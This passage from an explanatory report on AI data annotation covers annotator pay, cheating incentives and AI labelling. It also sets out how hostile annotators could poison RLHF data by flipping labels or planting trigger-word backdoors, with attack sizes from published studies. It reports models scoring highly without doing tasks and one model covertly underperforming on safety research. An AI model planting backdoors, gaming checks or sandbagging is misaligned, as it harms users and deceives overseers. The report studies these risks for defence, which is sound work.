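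Mercor's projects can also end abruptly. Futurism reports that the company closed a Meta project, Musen, that had employed about 5,000 people at its peak. Workers had expected it to last until December, according to VnExpress' *World’s youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts*. Vermes' *The AI Industry Is Secretly Powered by Homeless People* describes a worker who took a Mercor job at $55 an hour and learned after two weeks that the contract was ending. When Mercor's office staff complained about sudden firings, a spokesperson told Gazetteer SF, for *New troubles at Mercor*, that the company bases such decisions on performance, business and customer needs.

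Dismissal is a weaker threat on short projects. Suppose that shortcuts save an annotator $100 worth of time a week and carry a 5% weekly chance of dismissal, and that the job pays $200 a week more than the next best option. If the annotator expects another 50 weeks of work, dismissal costs $10,000, so a week of cheating has an expected cost of $500. With only two weeks left, the expected cost is $20, which is less than the $100 saved.

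Firing people for slowness makes the threat of dismissal less effective against cheating, even on long projects. If careful work carries a 4% weekly chance of dismissal and cheating raises it to 5%, the expected cost of cheating over 50 weeks is $100, no more than the shortcut saves.

### Pay by country

Many vendors tie their lowest rates to local wages. Appen told Silva, who works for the Dutch research group SOMO, that everyone now earns at least the equivalent of their local minimum wage. Scale AI said its safeguards have the same effect. Such a minimum protects workers but allows very different pay for the same task. Silva also cites a survey by Fairwork, a research project that rates digital platforms. The survey found much worse conditions in poorer countries, even when people did the same tasks equally well for the same client.

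In a survey of data workers in Egypt, Raymond (2026) found that they earned an average of about $59 a month from platforms, compared with a national minimum wage of $147. Three in four depended on the platforms to pay their bills. Respondents to the American survey typically earned about $1,885 a month, 32 times as much, though some of that gap may come from different hours and tasks. ADM+S, an Australian research centre, reports that workers in China can't access American platforms, which generally offer better-paid tasks, and risk a ban if they use a VPN to hide their location.

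These differences give people in poorer countries a reason to work through accounts registered elsewhere, even if they intend to do every task properly. Their labels may be good, but the developer will be wrong about who produced them, which matters if it wanted the judgements of people in a particular country. A worker using a false identity also can't contest a ban or report a bad instruction without risking exposure.

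### What labour groups would change

AWU-CWA and TechEquity want vendors to pay for all working time, including training and searching for tasks. They also ask for realistic productivity targets, clear feedback, information about how long projects will last, and quick, independent appeals against suspensions. Paying for training is partly a matter of fairness. In AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, the sociologist Milagros Miceli argues that companies present training as a qualification even though the skills are mostly useless outside the project. Paid training would also remove a reason for workers to rush through the instructions.

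An annotator who finds a contradiction in the instructions needs somewhere to report it. One fact-checker in Florida guessed that poor instructions cause 75% of bad or unusable work. A reporting channel would be a cheap way to test this guess if the vendor paid people for the time they spent reporting. The sponsors also want confidentiality agreements that let workers raise concerns publicly.

Some vendors have accepted parts of this programme. In 2024, contractors who worked on Google Help for Accenture won 30 days' notice of layoffs, six weeks' severance pay and a ban on software that tracks keystrokes and mouse movements.

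Allowing appeals is harder to reconcile with catching cheats. According to an internal document that Cox obtained, reviewers on OpenAI work must not explain why they suspect chatbot use, because people who know the signs can hide them. Krista Pawloski, who works on Amazon Mechanical Turk, has heard similar reasoning about scammers and objects that honest people are punished too. One compromise would be to let an independent person examine the evidence and hear the annotator's account without publishing the detection methods.

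Vendors may fear that paying for better conditions will lose them clients. US workers who trained Google's AI through Appen won a raise from $10 to $14.50 an hour, and a year later Google ended its contract with Appen, which supplied about 30% of Appen's revenue. Google said it wanted to improve efficiency, and the timing doesn't prove that the raise was the reason. Still, the episode helps explain why labour groups direct many of their demands at the developers. *The Problems with Proxies* (2024) argues that the clients who commission the work probably have the most influence, because both platforms and workers depend on them. AWU-CWA and TechEquity want technology companies to share their subcontractors' legal liability as employers.

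Lawsuits are another source of pressure. According to bianet, Scale AI agreed in April 2026 to pay $12.5 million to settle claims that included unpaid waiting time and invasive screen monitoring.

### How well the evidence supports the argument

The surveys document hardship and pressure, but they seldom measure label quality. The evidence that these conditions cause misconduct comes mainly from individual accounts like the retail specialist's, and people who cheat have a reason to blame their employer. Other workers under similar pressure worked unpaid, skipped tasks or quit. Working conditions may make cheating more tempting, but something else must help explain who cheats.

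Low pay can't be the whole explanation either. Mercor says it pays an average of $111 an hour, yet it has caught annotators using AI. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes an OpenAI project in which contractors summarize what ChatGPT users want and then rate possible replies. The work pays more than $50 an hour, according to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*. Vendors have fired several people for using AI on various OpenAI projects, though not necessarily this one. One of them told Cox that they had "just needed a little boost" and had felt no joy in the work.

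Defenders of this view can reply that a job with high hourly pay can still have bad conditions. The Project Lily reviewer also said that the guidelines kept changing and often contradicted themselves, and people in the $55 and $150 jobs at Mercor and Uber got little or no work. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, since almost any annotator who cheats will have had something to complain about. Supporters of the theory need to say in advance which conditions matter and how much misconduct should fall when those conditions improve.

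A vendor could test this view by randomly giving some annotators the current time limit and others a longer one, and paying half of each group for any time over the limit. Everyone would need the same tasks, instructions and hourly rate, so that differences in these didn't affect the result. Experts would then check a sample of the labels without knowing which group each came from.

More time would probably improve labels even if nobody had been cheating, because honest people would make fewer mistakes. The researchers would have to measure misconduct separately from label quality, and equally well in every group. If they removed tracking software only from the group with better conditions, cheating there might appear to fall because it had become harder to detect.

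The experiment would also need about 435 annotators on each time limit, or 870 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the share of cheats from 10% to 5% at the 5% significance level. It would need more if the vendor assigned time limits to whole teams to keep the groups from discussing them on Slack. And it would have to count the people who left, because a harsh time limit might seem to produce good labels only after driving away the slower, more careful workers.

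## The view that some annotators must be treated as attackers

A tired annotator who guesses makes errors in both directions, and over thousands of labels many of them cancel out. An annotator who wants the model to praise a certain product can make every error favor that product. Security researchers argue that developers should plan for such annotators even if they are rare.

Checks designed to catch low effort will probably miss deliberate attackers. Someone who lies on one pair in twenty can still read every pair, pass most golden questions and give the same answer when a pair is repeated. Better pay and longer time limits wouldn't change what an attacker wants. Some people may have a motive. *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) suggests that marketing teams would like chatbots to praise their products and criticise their competitors'. One contractor has admitted choosing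 the worst answers on purpose, and infiltrators may have reached at least one vendor.

### What the attacker controls

A threat model specifies what an attacker can change, how much of the data they can reach and what they want to achieve. The published attacks on human feedback differ most in what the attacker can change.

An annotator who just compares answers controls only the label. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) considers this the most realistic case, and *RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) studies it too. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) assumes a more powerful attacker, who writes the prompt and then ranks the answers, as annotators did for a well-known Anthropic dataset.

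In *Best-of-Venom*, the attacker adds complete comparisons, including the answers. This attacker is closer to a company that supplies datasets, or to an annotator who writes ideal answers. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) considers a dishonest training platform that flips its customers' labels on a chosen topic. A dishonest data vendor could do much the same to the labels it delivers.

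Some attackers want a general change in the model's behaviour, such as longer answers or more mentions of a brand. Others want a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a trigger, such as a secret word. Backdoors are harder to find because a developer who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to test for it.

### Misleading the reward model

Rando and Tramèr worked with about 42,500 comparisons from the Anthropic dataset, in which people had chosen the less harmful of two answers. They simulated an annotator who plants a backdoor that would make the chatbot comply with any harmful request containing a secret word. After they altered 212 comparisons, or 0.5%, a reward model with 7 billion parameters gave the safer answer the higher score on only 42.5% of prompts with the secret word, down from 73.3%. With 5% altered, the figure fell to 28.2%. A reward model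 almost twice the size was just as vulnerable.

On prompts without the secret word, accuracy stayed at about 74% throughout. A developer who tested the reward model on ordinary prompts would have seen nothing wrong.

Baumgärtner and colleagues tried to make models produce positive or negative text about six companies and groups, including Coca-Cola and Planned Parenthood. They planted 3,500 comparisons among 349,000 taken from Reddit, and 2,000 among 44,000 from another part of the Anthropic data. On average, the resulting reward models scored the planted answers higher in 80% to 95% of comparisons with good answers that people had originally chosen. For reward models trained on clean data, the figure was 14% to 67%.

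### Changing the chatbot

Corrupting a reward model doesn't always corrupt the chatbot trained with it. In Rando and Tramèr's main experiment, the backdoor appeared in the chatbot only once they had altered 5% of the comparisons (about 2,100), ten times as many as had corrupted the reward model. They lowered this to 3% by running the last stage of training twice, which gave a weaker backdoor, or by targeting only requests about murder, which gave a narrower one.

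Rando and Tramèr offer a plausible explanation for the gap. In the last stage, the attacker no longer chooses or labels the answers, so the chatbot has to produce a harmful answer itself before the reward model can reward it. This happens less often when few prompts contain the secret word. They also suspect that RLHF can withstand a fair number of false labels because honest annotators disagree so much.

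Attackers with less ambitious aims can succeed by controlling only the labels. In *RLHFPoison*, the aim was to make a chatbot's answers longer, which costs customers more when companies charge by length. Wang and colleagues flipped 5% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF and used the data to train LLaMA-7B. Its answers were longer than a cleanly trained version's on 73% of prompts, and averaged 86 tokens (pieces of words) instead of 63. The share of harmful answers rose from 7.4% to 9.9%, which a developer might attribute to chance.

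In *Best-of-Venom*, 18 of 24 attacks succeeded. Baumgärtner and colleagues counted an attack as successful if, after three rounds of training, at least 10% of the chatbot's answers mentioned the target in the intended tone and the share had been rising. In ten of the attacks, the chatbot mentioned the target favourably in at least 95% of its answers, even where the mention was irrelevant, which users would quickly notice. Negative mentions were harder to produce, and in five cases they appeared in no more than 3% of answers.

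The planted comparisons made up only 1% of the Reddit comparisons, against 5% for Rando and Tramèr, but the planted answers also made up 5.1% of the examples that the chatbot learned to imitate before RLHF. When Baumgärtner and colleagues had a clean reward model choose among the chatbot's early answers, it seldom picked the planted ones.

### Whether the share or the number matters

Rando and Tramèr's dataset was small. If an attacker always needs 5% of the labels, poisoning a million comparisons would take 50,000 false ones. If the attacker needs a fixed number, about 2,100 would be enough, and an annotator who labels 1,000 pairs a week could produce them in just over two weeks.

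For comparisons, theory favours the share. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, study direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the chatbot directly on comparisons without a separate reward model. In a simplified version of DPO, flipping a label shifts the direction of training by a fixed amount, whatever the model has learned so far. They prove that

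$$\text{flips needed} \;\ge\; \frac{\lVert g^\dagger \rVert}{2\beta}$$

Here ‖*g*†‖ measures how strongly training on the honest labels would pull the model away from the attacker's target, and β is a setting that scales the effect of each comparison. This pull adds up over the whole dataset, so doubling the number of comparisons should roughly double the minimum number of flips. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) analyses attackers who add comparisons instead of flipping them. According to Yang and colleagues, that paper also finds that the number of added comparisons needed grows in proportion to the existing data.

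An attacker can reduce the share of labels they need to flip by choosing them well, but only modestly in tests so far. Kusaka and colleagues started from the 5% attack in *RLHFPoison* and looked for flips they could drop. They dropped 8% to 13% of the flips on a dataset of 74,000 comparisons, and 20% to 30% on one of 161,000. The largest reduction would bring 5% down to about 3.5%, but the attack then lengthened answers only about half as much.

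For text that a model learns to imitate, the number of poisoned documents seems to matter more than their share of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. One hundred poisoned documents were not enough to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, but 250 were enough at every size, although the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

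They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on example answers to comply with harmful requests containing a trigger. Adding more clean examples made little difference to the attack. They didn't test preference labels, so their result doesn't contradict the theory. But it suggests that an annotator who writes ideal answers could do more damage per item than one who compares answers, and that a larger dataset wouldn't reduce the damage.

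### From shares to people

Suppose 1,000 annotators each contribute the same number of labels, and each comparison gets one label. Five colluders who falsify every label they submit would then corrupt 0.5% of the data, and 50 would corrupt 5%.

Other ways of organising the work raise these numbers. If three people judge each pair and the majority decides, colluders who make up a share *q* of the annotators will outvote the honest ones on 3*q*² − 2*q*³ of the pairs. Rando and Tramèr also mention having one annotator write the prompt and another rank the answers. If these jobs are assigned at random, colluders would do both on only *q*² of the comparisons.

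| Share of data to falsify | One label per comparison | Majority of three labels | Separate prompt writer and ranker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5 people | about 41 | about 71 |
| 3% | 30 people | about 104 | about 173 |
| 5% | 50 people | about 135 | about 224 |

The column for majority votes is too optimistic, because it assumes that honest annotators always agree. If they agree only 72.6% of the time, as InstructGPT's labellers did, and every pair is equally hard, 50 colluders among 1,000 would spoil about 3.8% of the majority verdicts. Without voting, they would spoil about 4.2% of the labels rather than 5%, since some of those labels would have been wrong anyway. Voting helps little because one dishonest vote decides any pair on which two honest annotators disagree.

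The numbers in the first column, on the other hand, are too low for attackers who control only the labels. Wang and colleagues assumed that the attacker could see the whole dataset and choose the most useful 5% of labels to flip. With random assignment, 50 colluders would receive only about a twentieth of those labels, or 0.25% of the dataset, and their other flips would have to be less useful ones. When Wang and colleagues flipped labels chosen at random from those that favoured shorter answers, the chatbot gave longer answers than the clean version on 57% of prompts, compared with 73% when they flipped the most useful labels. If half the pairs were of any use to the attackers, they would need 100 people to flip 5% of all labels.

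Random assignment is less of an obstacle to a backdoor attacker who writes the prompts. Rando and Tramèr found that altering randomly chosen comparisons misled the reward model about as well as altering the most harmful ones, so their attacker doesn't need to see anyone else's work.

A small team of annotators is easier to vet than a large one, but each member has far more influence over the data. If InstructGPT's 40 or so labellers had contributed equally, two of them would have supplied 5% of the labels. On the same assumption, it would have taken at least 320 of the more than 6,400 annotators who worked on NVIDIA's dataset to supply that share.

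Large conspiracies are also hard to keep secret. If each member has a 2% chance of exposing the scheme, a group of five has about a 10% chance of being exposed and a group of 50 has about a 64% chance. This protection disappears if one person can run many accounts. One person with 50 accounts, or five people with ten each, could supply 5% of the labels. These accounts would sometimes receive the same pair, and their matching false labels would look like independent agreement.

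### How well the experiments fit real pipelines

Developers can reply that the experiments favor the attacker. Rando and Tramèr say that falsifying 5% of labels may be impractical, and they assume that nobody checks for false labels and that the developer reuses the annotators' prompts in the final training stage. Real developers mix data from several sources. If a developer buys equal amounts from five vendors, colluders at one vendor would have to falsify a quarter of its labels to reach 5% overall. The chatbots in these RLHF experiments had at most 13 billion parameters, and the attackers were researchers editing stored datasets. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that the feasibility of attacking through contractors is "less well studied". Developers can also say that no public case shows a hired annotator altering a deployed model.

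These are good reasons to doubt that a lone annotator could easily take over a large model, but filtering and testing are weaker defences than they sound. Wang and colleagues tried removing the 5% of labels that differed most from the reward model's predictions. The chatbot still gave longer answers on 65% of prompts, and its share of harmful answers rose from 9.9% to 12.0%. The filter may have discarded honest labels that the model needed.

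Ordinary tests can miss the damage. *SAFER* (2025) reports that carefully chosen label flips made small reward models much worse at judging safety while hardly affecting their scores on general chat. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, built poisoned training data that raised the model's benchmark score and gave it a backdoor in all 30 combinations of task, model and type of attack. The backdoor worked on 82% to 100% of new prompts with the trigger. A developer therefore can't assume that data is safe just because it improves the model. Their attacker supplies whole datasets, though, so the result applies more to vendors than to individual annotators.

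The lack of public cases is more reassuring about obvious attacks than hidden ones. The public would know if someone had made a popular chatbot recommend Coca-Cola in 95% of its answers, but probably only the attacker would know about a backdoor that had not been used yet.

### Limits on one person's influence

On this view, verifying identity matters most because every other limit depends on it. If each account may supply at most 0.1% of the labels, one person with 50 accounts can still supply 5%. With verified identities, supplying 5% takes at least 50 people.

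A cap on each person's share of the labels also helps developers use technical defences that require an upper limit on the number of false labels. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) describes one that removes or gives less weight to the comparisons that would do the most damage if someone had flipped them, without trying to identify the false labels. The mathematical guarantee fails if the limit is too low, but setting it too high means throwing away good data. A developer who caps each person at 0.1% of the labels and assumes at most ten colluders can set the limit at 1%.

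Yang and colleagues tested this on 160,000 comparisons with 30% of the labels flipped, which they describe as a stress test and not an estimate of how common attacks are. When the attacker flipped the most damaging labels, removing the riskiest comparisons cut the distance between the trained model and an honestly trained one by almost 90%. Against an attacker with a specific target, a version of the defence reduced that distance by only 9% more than a standard safeguard alone. When attackers flipped a smaller share of the labels, the defence sometimes did more harm than good.

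Random assignment stops annotators from choosing the topics they want to influence. Having different people write prompts and rank answers makes backdoors harder to plant. For whole datasets, Baumgärtner and colleagues similarly recommend getting the comparisons for the reward model from a trusted source, or at least from a different one than the example answers. An attacker would then have to corrupt both sources.

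Provenance records show who produced each label, through which vendor and under which instructions. *PoisonBench* (2024) points out that the owner of a model usually lacks a full history of its preference data. Provenance records don't prevent an attack, but a developer who discovers one can use them to remove everything the attacker submitted and then retrain the model. They can also reveal an annotator who agrees with colleagues on most subjects but disagrees with them on one, although an honest annotator with strong views would look the same.

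Strict identity checks would also exclude many honest people. To a security team, a careful worker who uses an account registered in another country looks like someone running several accounts. Vendors could make the two easier to tell apart by offering the same tasks at the same pay in more countries, since honest workers would then have less reason to hide where they live.

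## The view that AI should replace most human labelling

A developer that can't tell careful annotators from careless or hostile ones could stop hiring most of them and use a language model to do the labelling. A model doesn't get tired, open extra accounts or depend on the next project for income. In *ChatGPT outperforms crowd workers for text-annotation tasks* (2023), Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli had ChatGPT sort tweets and news articles by relevance, topic, stance and framing. Measured against the labels of trained research assistants, ChatGPT was about 25 percentage points more accurate on average than workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Its runs also agreed with each other more often than people did, and each label cost less than a third of a cent.

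Some of those workers replied through Turkopticon, a group that organizes Mechanical Turk workers. In Tech Workers Coalition's *Beware the Hype* (2023), the group objected that sorting tweets is a tiny part of AI work and that the study had not been peer reviewed. A leading journal published the study three months later, so only the first objection still holds. Turkopticon also wrote that customers tend to blame workers for flaws in tasks the customers designed. If so, a customer who switches to a model will pay less but still get the same bad labels.

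Researchers have mostly sided with Gilardi and his colleagues. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 93 papers on using language models to annotate text for social science. Of these, 85 recommended it, at least under some conditions, and 48 of the 85 did nothing to validate the models.

### Three substitutes for a human label

The first substitute is AI feedback guided by written principles. Anthropic introduced it in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), which replaced human labels about harm with 16 short principles:

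1. The model answers a harmful request, criticizes its own answer in light of a principle and rewrites it. The developer trains the model on the rewritten answers.
2. The retrained model writes two answers to each of many new prompts.
3. A judge model reads the prompt, both answers and one principle picked at random, and gives the probability that each answer is the better one.
4. The developer fits a reward model to these probabilities and trains the chatbot against it, as in RLHF.

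Anthropic still used human labels for helpfulness.

An AI judge's probabilities carry more information than a human annotator's choice between two answers. Training on a human choice always pushes the reward model to raise the chosen answer's score relative to the other's, however unsure the annotator was. If the judge gives answer A a probability *q*, the push on the gap between A's score and B's is *q* − σ(gap), where σ is the logistic function. This falls to zero when the reward model also gives A a probability of *q*. For *q* = 0.6, that happens at a gap of about 0.4.

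Another method is to grade answers against a rubric. The professional who writes it gives each item a weight, *w*. A judge model then marks each item as met (*c* = 1) or not (*c* = 0), and the answer's score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i w_i c_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The developer can use this score directly as the reward in training. One rubric can grade thousands of attempts at the same task, so the developer pays a person once per task rather than once per answer.

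Automatic checks go further and remove the judge. The model writes a program, a computer runs it against tests, and the model gets a reward if the tests pass. 凤凰网 credits this trial and error with making models good at software engineering while chatbots trained on people's ratings sounded clever but remained unreliable.

However, a check only covers what its author thought of. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* describes a test in which the security company Gray Swan measured how often models got a high score without doing the task. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. If a developer rewards such answers in training, the model will produce more of them.

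### Fewer people with more influence

People still write the principles, rubrics and tests, and each affects far more of the training than a single label does. An annotator who submits 1,000 labels a week for four weeks supplies 0.4% of a million human labels. If the judge model applies one of 16 principles at random for each label, the person who wrote one principle influences about 6% of the labels, although the wording matters only where it changes the verdict. Whoever picks the judge model and writes its instructions influences all the labels.

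With principles, this concentration probably helps. An author would find it hard to slip in something self-serving, because dozens of people can read 16 sentences and Anthropic printed its list in the paper.

Rubrics are harder to police because a developer needs so many of them and each can take hours to write. If a tired analyst adds a wrong item worth 3 points out of 10, every answer without the mistake loses 30% of its score, so the model learns to repeat the mistake. The retail specialist who secretly asked ChatGPT how to stump it was already doing this kind of work, so the shift to AI labelling hadn't removed her reasons to cheat.

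Choosing which model does the labelling gives people another opportunity for misconduct. A dishonest researcher could get a chosen result by picking a convenient model and rewording the prompt, without falsifying any labels, and the published result would look like any other. To measure the risk, Baumann and colleagues repeated 37 annotation tasks from 21 published studies with 18 models. They used the 13 million resulting labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos are more right-wing on economics than Labour ones. At least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant effect for 94.4% of the hypotheses where no real effect existed. Some combinations could also hide 98.1% of the real effects and reverse the direction of 68.3% of them.

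A company that wanted a good safety score could likewise choose the AI judge that gave it one. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) compares GPT and Llama as judges of 16 small models' answers. The two judges gave the same label 75% of the time on one safety test and 81% on another, and their disagreements changed the models' ranking.

AI labellers earn no wage, but they may still work below their ability. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, discusses OpenAI's finding that one of its models covertly did worse work on safety research than it could have. The finding was about research, not labelling, but if a model underperformed at labelling in the same way, the developer couldn't fix the problem by paying it a bonus.

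### Errors that do not cancel

Suppose that several judges score the same answer, and that each judge's error has variance σ². Let ρ be the correlation between any two judges' errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always make the same mistake. When the developer averages *n* judges, the variance of the remaining error is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

Averaging the scores of 20 judges reduces the variance to a twentieth of a single judge's if their errors are independent. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the variance only falls to 52.5%, which is slightly worse than with two independent judges. Asking one model the same question 20 times is worse still if it makes the same mistake each time.

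When each pair gets only one label, random mistakes largely cancel out over a big dataset, but the reward model will learn a labeller's habit, such as favouring long answers. A judge model's habit affects the whole dataset rather than just one annotator's share of the labels.

Stolwijk, Boukes and Trilling (2025), in *Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?*, tested whether different models make the same mistakes. They combined four models with five prompts to get 20 AI annotators, which labelled 2,459 YouTube comments as rational or not. Most matched the human coders on about 85% of comments. All 20 matched the coders on about 20% of comments, compared with the 4% or so expected if their errors had been independent (0.85²⁰).

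Some comments may have been easy, so Stolwijk and colleagues also simulated annotators who never erred on those and erred independently on the rest. On nearly every comment, at least 13 of the 20 simulated annotators matched the coders. The real models reached that level of agreement on only about 80% of comments. In the simulation that fitted best, the models' labels varied around a shared answer of their own rather than the coders' answer.

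Using AI labels instead of human ones changed the conclusions. The human labels showed no significant link between satirical videos and rational comments, but the labels from every AI annotator showed a positive one. Picking the model that best matched the human coders didn't help, because on rationality the models that matched them better had more bias.

The study didn't compare the models with a crowd of human annotators, so it doesn't show that people's errors would have cancelled out. People also share habits, especially if the same vendor trained them all. When the models agree with each other but not with the coders, the coders may sometimes be wrong.

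Honest researchers can also draw wrong conclusions from AI labels. In Baumann and colleagues' tests, a reasonable choice of model and prompt led to the wrong conclusion for about 31% of hypotheses with the largest models and half with the smallest. The rate ranged from 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for classifying ideology. It was no lower on tasks where human coders agreed with each other, so a developer can't use human agreement to decide which tasks are safe to automate.

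Using 100 human labels and no AI labels kept false positives to around 10%, while mixing human and AI labels without a statistical correction produced rates of 30% to 40%. But even with 1,000 human labels, about 20% of conclusions were wrong, counting missed real effects.

Those models are now well behind the best, but stronger ones still disagree on simple questions. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026) asked judge models whether a chatbot's answer refused a request, warned of danger or told the user to be careful. The researchers predicted that any two judges would agree at least 85% of the time, but GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 agreed 77% of the time. That is not far above the 72.6% agreement among InstructGPT's labellers, whose task was different and probably harder.

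### A test on safety research proposals

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested AI judges on work that has no answer key. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety research, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers read each set of proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

Before the discussion, researchers agreed on which proposal was better only 53% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. After it, researchers who reported strong confidence agreed with those in the other pair 68% of the time. Baig and colleagues then kept only comparisons with a gap of at least two points, which left 92 comparisons and an estimated human agreement of 77%.

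The best model that Baig and colleagues tested, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' labels on 60% of the pairs of proposals. Random guessing would do at least that well about 4% of the time, and Fable 5 was the best of many models, so its result could be partly luck. Almost all the models scored close enough to 50% to have been guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best on general tests of AI agents. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. When both proposals answered the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how directly each one answered it.

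A reader commenting on *TASTE* pointed out that the comparison isn't quite fair to the models, because only the researchers had discussed the proposals with a colleague. One of the benchmark's creators conceded that it would be more accurate to say that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked the proposals over. Without the discussion and the filtering, individual experts would have been poor judges too.

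Newer models haven't closed the gap. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #195* that once a shortcut is removed, scores have been falling over time, especially for OpenAI's models, and have dropped below chance. He suggests the models may just have a different philosophy of research. That would fit a score below 50%, since guessing would give a score near 50%. With only 92 pairs, though, the low score could also be due to chance.

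### What developers still buy from people

AI does much better at research when an experiment can show who is right. Anthropic had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten failures that public benchmarks can measure, such as deception and sycophancy. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. But *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) points out that people still have to decide which measurements matter.

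The case for replacing human labellers with AI is strongest for code and other work that a computer can check. It is reasonable for simple sorting of text if the developer compares a sample of the AI's labels with careful human labels and tries more than one AI judge. It is weak where experts disagree or where the developer wants to know what a particular group of people thinks.

Developers' spending fits this. 凤凰网 describes Mercor projects in which lawyers, teachers or bankers spend days acting out a company's work. One team might invent a mining firm considering a move into data centres, and produce a hundred or more emails, spreadsheets and meeting notes. Another team uses the files to set tasks that a model fails, then writes the rubrics and ideal answers. A recent job advertisement sought experts in North American teenage humour who could explain a joke in clear, logical language.

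### Why annotators may not use AI secretly

A company that labels data with AI still has a reason to dismiss annotators who do the same, even though this can look hypocritical. The company can get a chatbot's opinion itself for a fraction of a cent. It pays a professional $100 an hour for something the chatbot can't supply, and an annotator who pastes in a chatbot's answer charges that rate without supplying it.

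When annotators secretly use AI, their labels also become unreliable as a check on it. Suppose a judge model is right on 80% of two-way choices and honest annotators are right on 90%, with independent errors. They would agree 74% of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1). If 40% of the annotators secretly copied the judge's answers, agreement would rise to 84.4%. A developer that still believed its annotators were independent and 90% accurate would conclude that the judge was right 93% of the time, and so seemed ready to replace them.

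For this reason, each person who checked the AI judges' labels for *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* had to confirm that they had used no AI. The researchers also left out a file whose labels were identical to another file's, though the duplication might have been an innocent mistake.

When a developer uses AI openly, it knows which model and prompt produced each label. It can compare several AI judges, correct a known bias or discard one model's labels after finding a fault. When an annotator secretly copies labels from an AI, the developer has none of this information and may mistake the labels for independent human opinions.

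Data vendors give another reason for banning annotators from using AI: models get worse when they train on AI-generated data, an effect called model collapse. This is a less convincing reason for a total ban, because developers routinely and deliberately train on AI-written answers, which they can filter because they know the source. A vendor could let annotators use AI on some tasks if they declared it, but it would have to pay enough for the declared work that hiding the chatbot wasn't more profitable.

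## How common misconduct is among annotators and data vendors

Researchers worried about careless and fraudulent work on crowdsourcing platforms long before chatbots existed. Since 2023, several teams have also tried to measure how many workers secretly use AI. Their estimates range from zero to 84%, depending on where they recruited workers, what they told them and how they looked for AI text. The workers in these studies were summarizing articles or answering academic surveys, not training a commercial model. The public evidence about annotators who work for AI developers comes from leaked documents, admissions, anonymous accounts and lawsuits.

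### The first estimates

For *Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk $1 in June of that year to condense the abstract of a medical paper to about 100 words. They chose the task because it is laborious for a person but easy for a chatbot. Forty-four workers produced 46 usable summaries.

Existing detectors worked poorly on such texts. GPTZero, a commercial tool, recognized only six of ten summaries the researchers produced with ChatGPT. They therefore trained their own classifier on the original abstracts, along with 128 summaries that people had written for an earlier study and 320 that ChatGPT had written. It classified 99% of the test summaries correctly.

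The classifier rated 21 of the 46 new summaries (46%) as more likely than not to be AI-written, and it assigned 15 of them (33%) a probability of at least 98%. Because the sample was small, the confidence intervals for these two shares together span 20% to 61%. Keystroke records gave the classifier some support, since it rated as human all five summaries that workers had typed without pasting. Pasting alone was weak evidence of AI use, because the other 41 summaries all involved some, and workers often pasted phrases from the abstract itself.

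These figures are not rates of misconduct. The instructions didn't mention AI, so a worker who used ChatGPT broke no stated rule.

Veselovsky, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, moved the task to Prolific, a platform that recruits people for academic research and employed two of the paper's authors. About a third of the first group used AI, by the classifier's estimate. The researchers then randomly assigned 720 more people to nine versions of the task. Some versions asked people not to use AI, either directly or by requesting a summary in their own words. Some made AI harder to use by showing the abstract as an image or blocking copying and pasting.

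The researchers measured AI use by running the classifier, asking people afterwards, and looking for strong signs such as an impossibly short completion time or stray text from ChatGPT's web page.

| Version of the task | Classifier's estimate | Admitted it | Strong signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request, no obstacle | 27.6% | 15.8% | 10.9% |
| Direct request | 24.0% | 3.0% | 7.1% |
| Abstract shown as an image | 21.5% | 10.4% | 2.6% |
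| Pasting blocked | 24.1% | 4.9% | 1.2% |
| Direct request and image | 15.9% | 6.6% | 4.0% |
| Direct request and pasting blocked | 15.8% | 9.1% | 0.0% |

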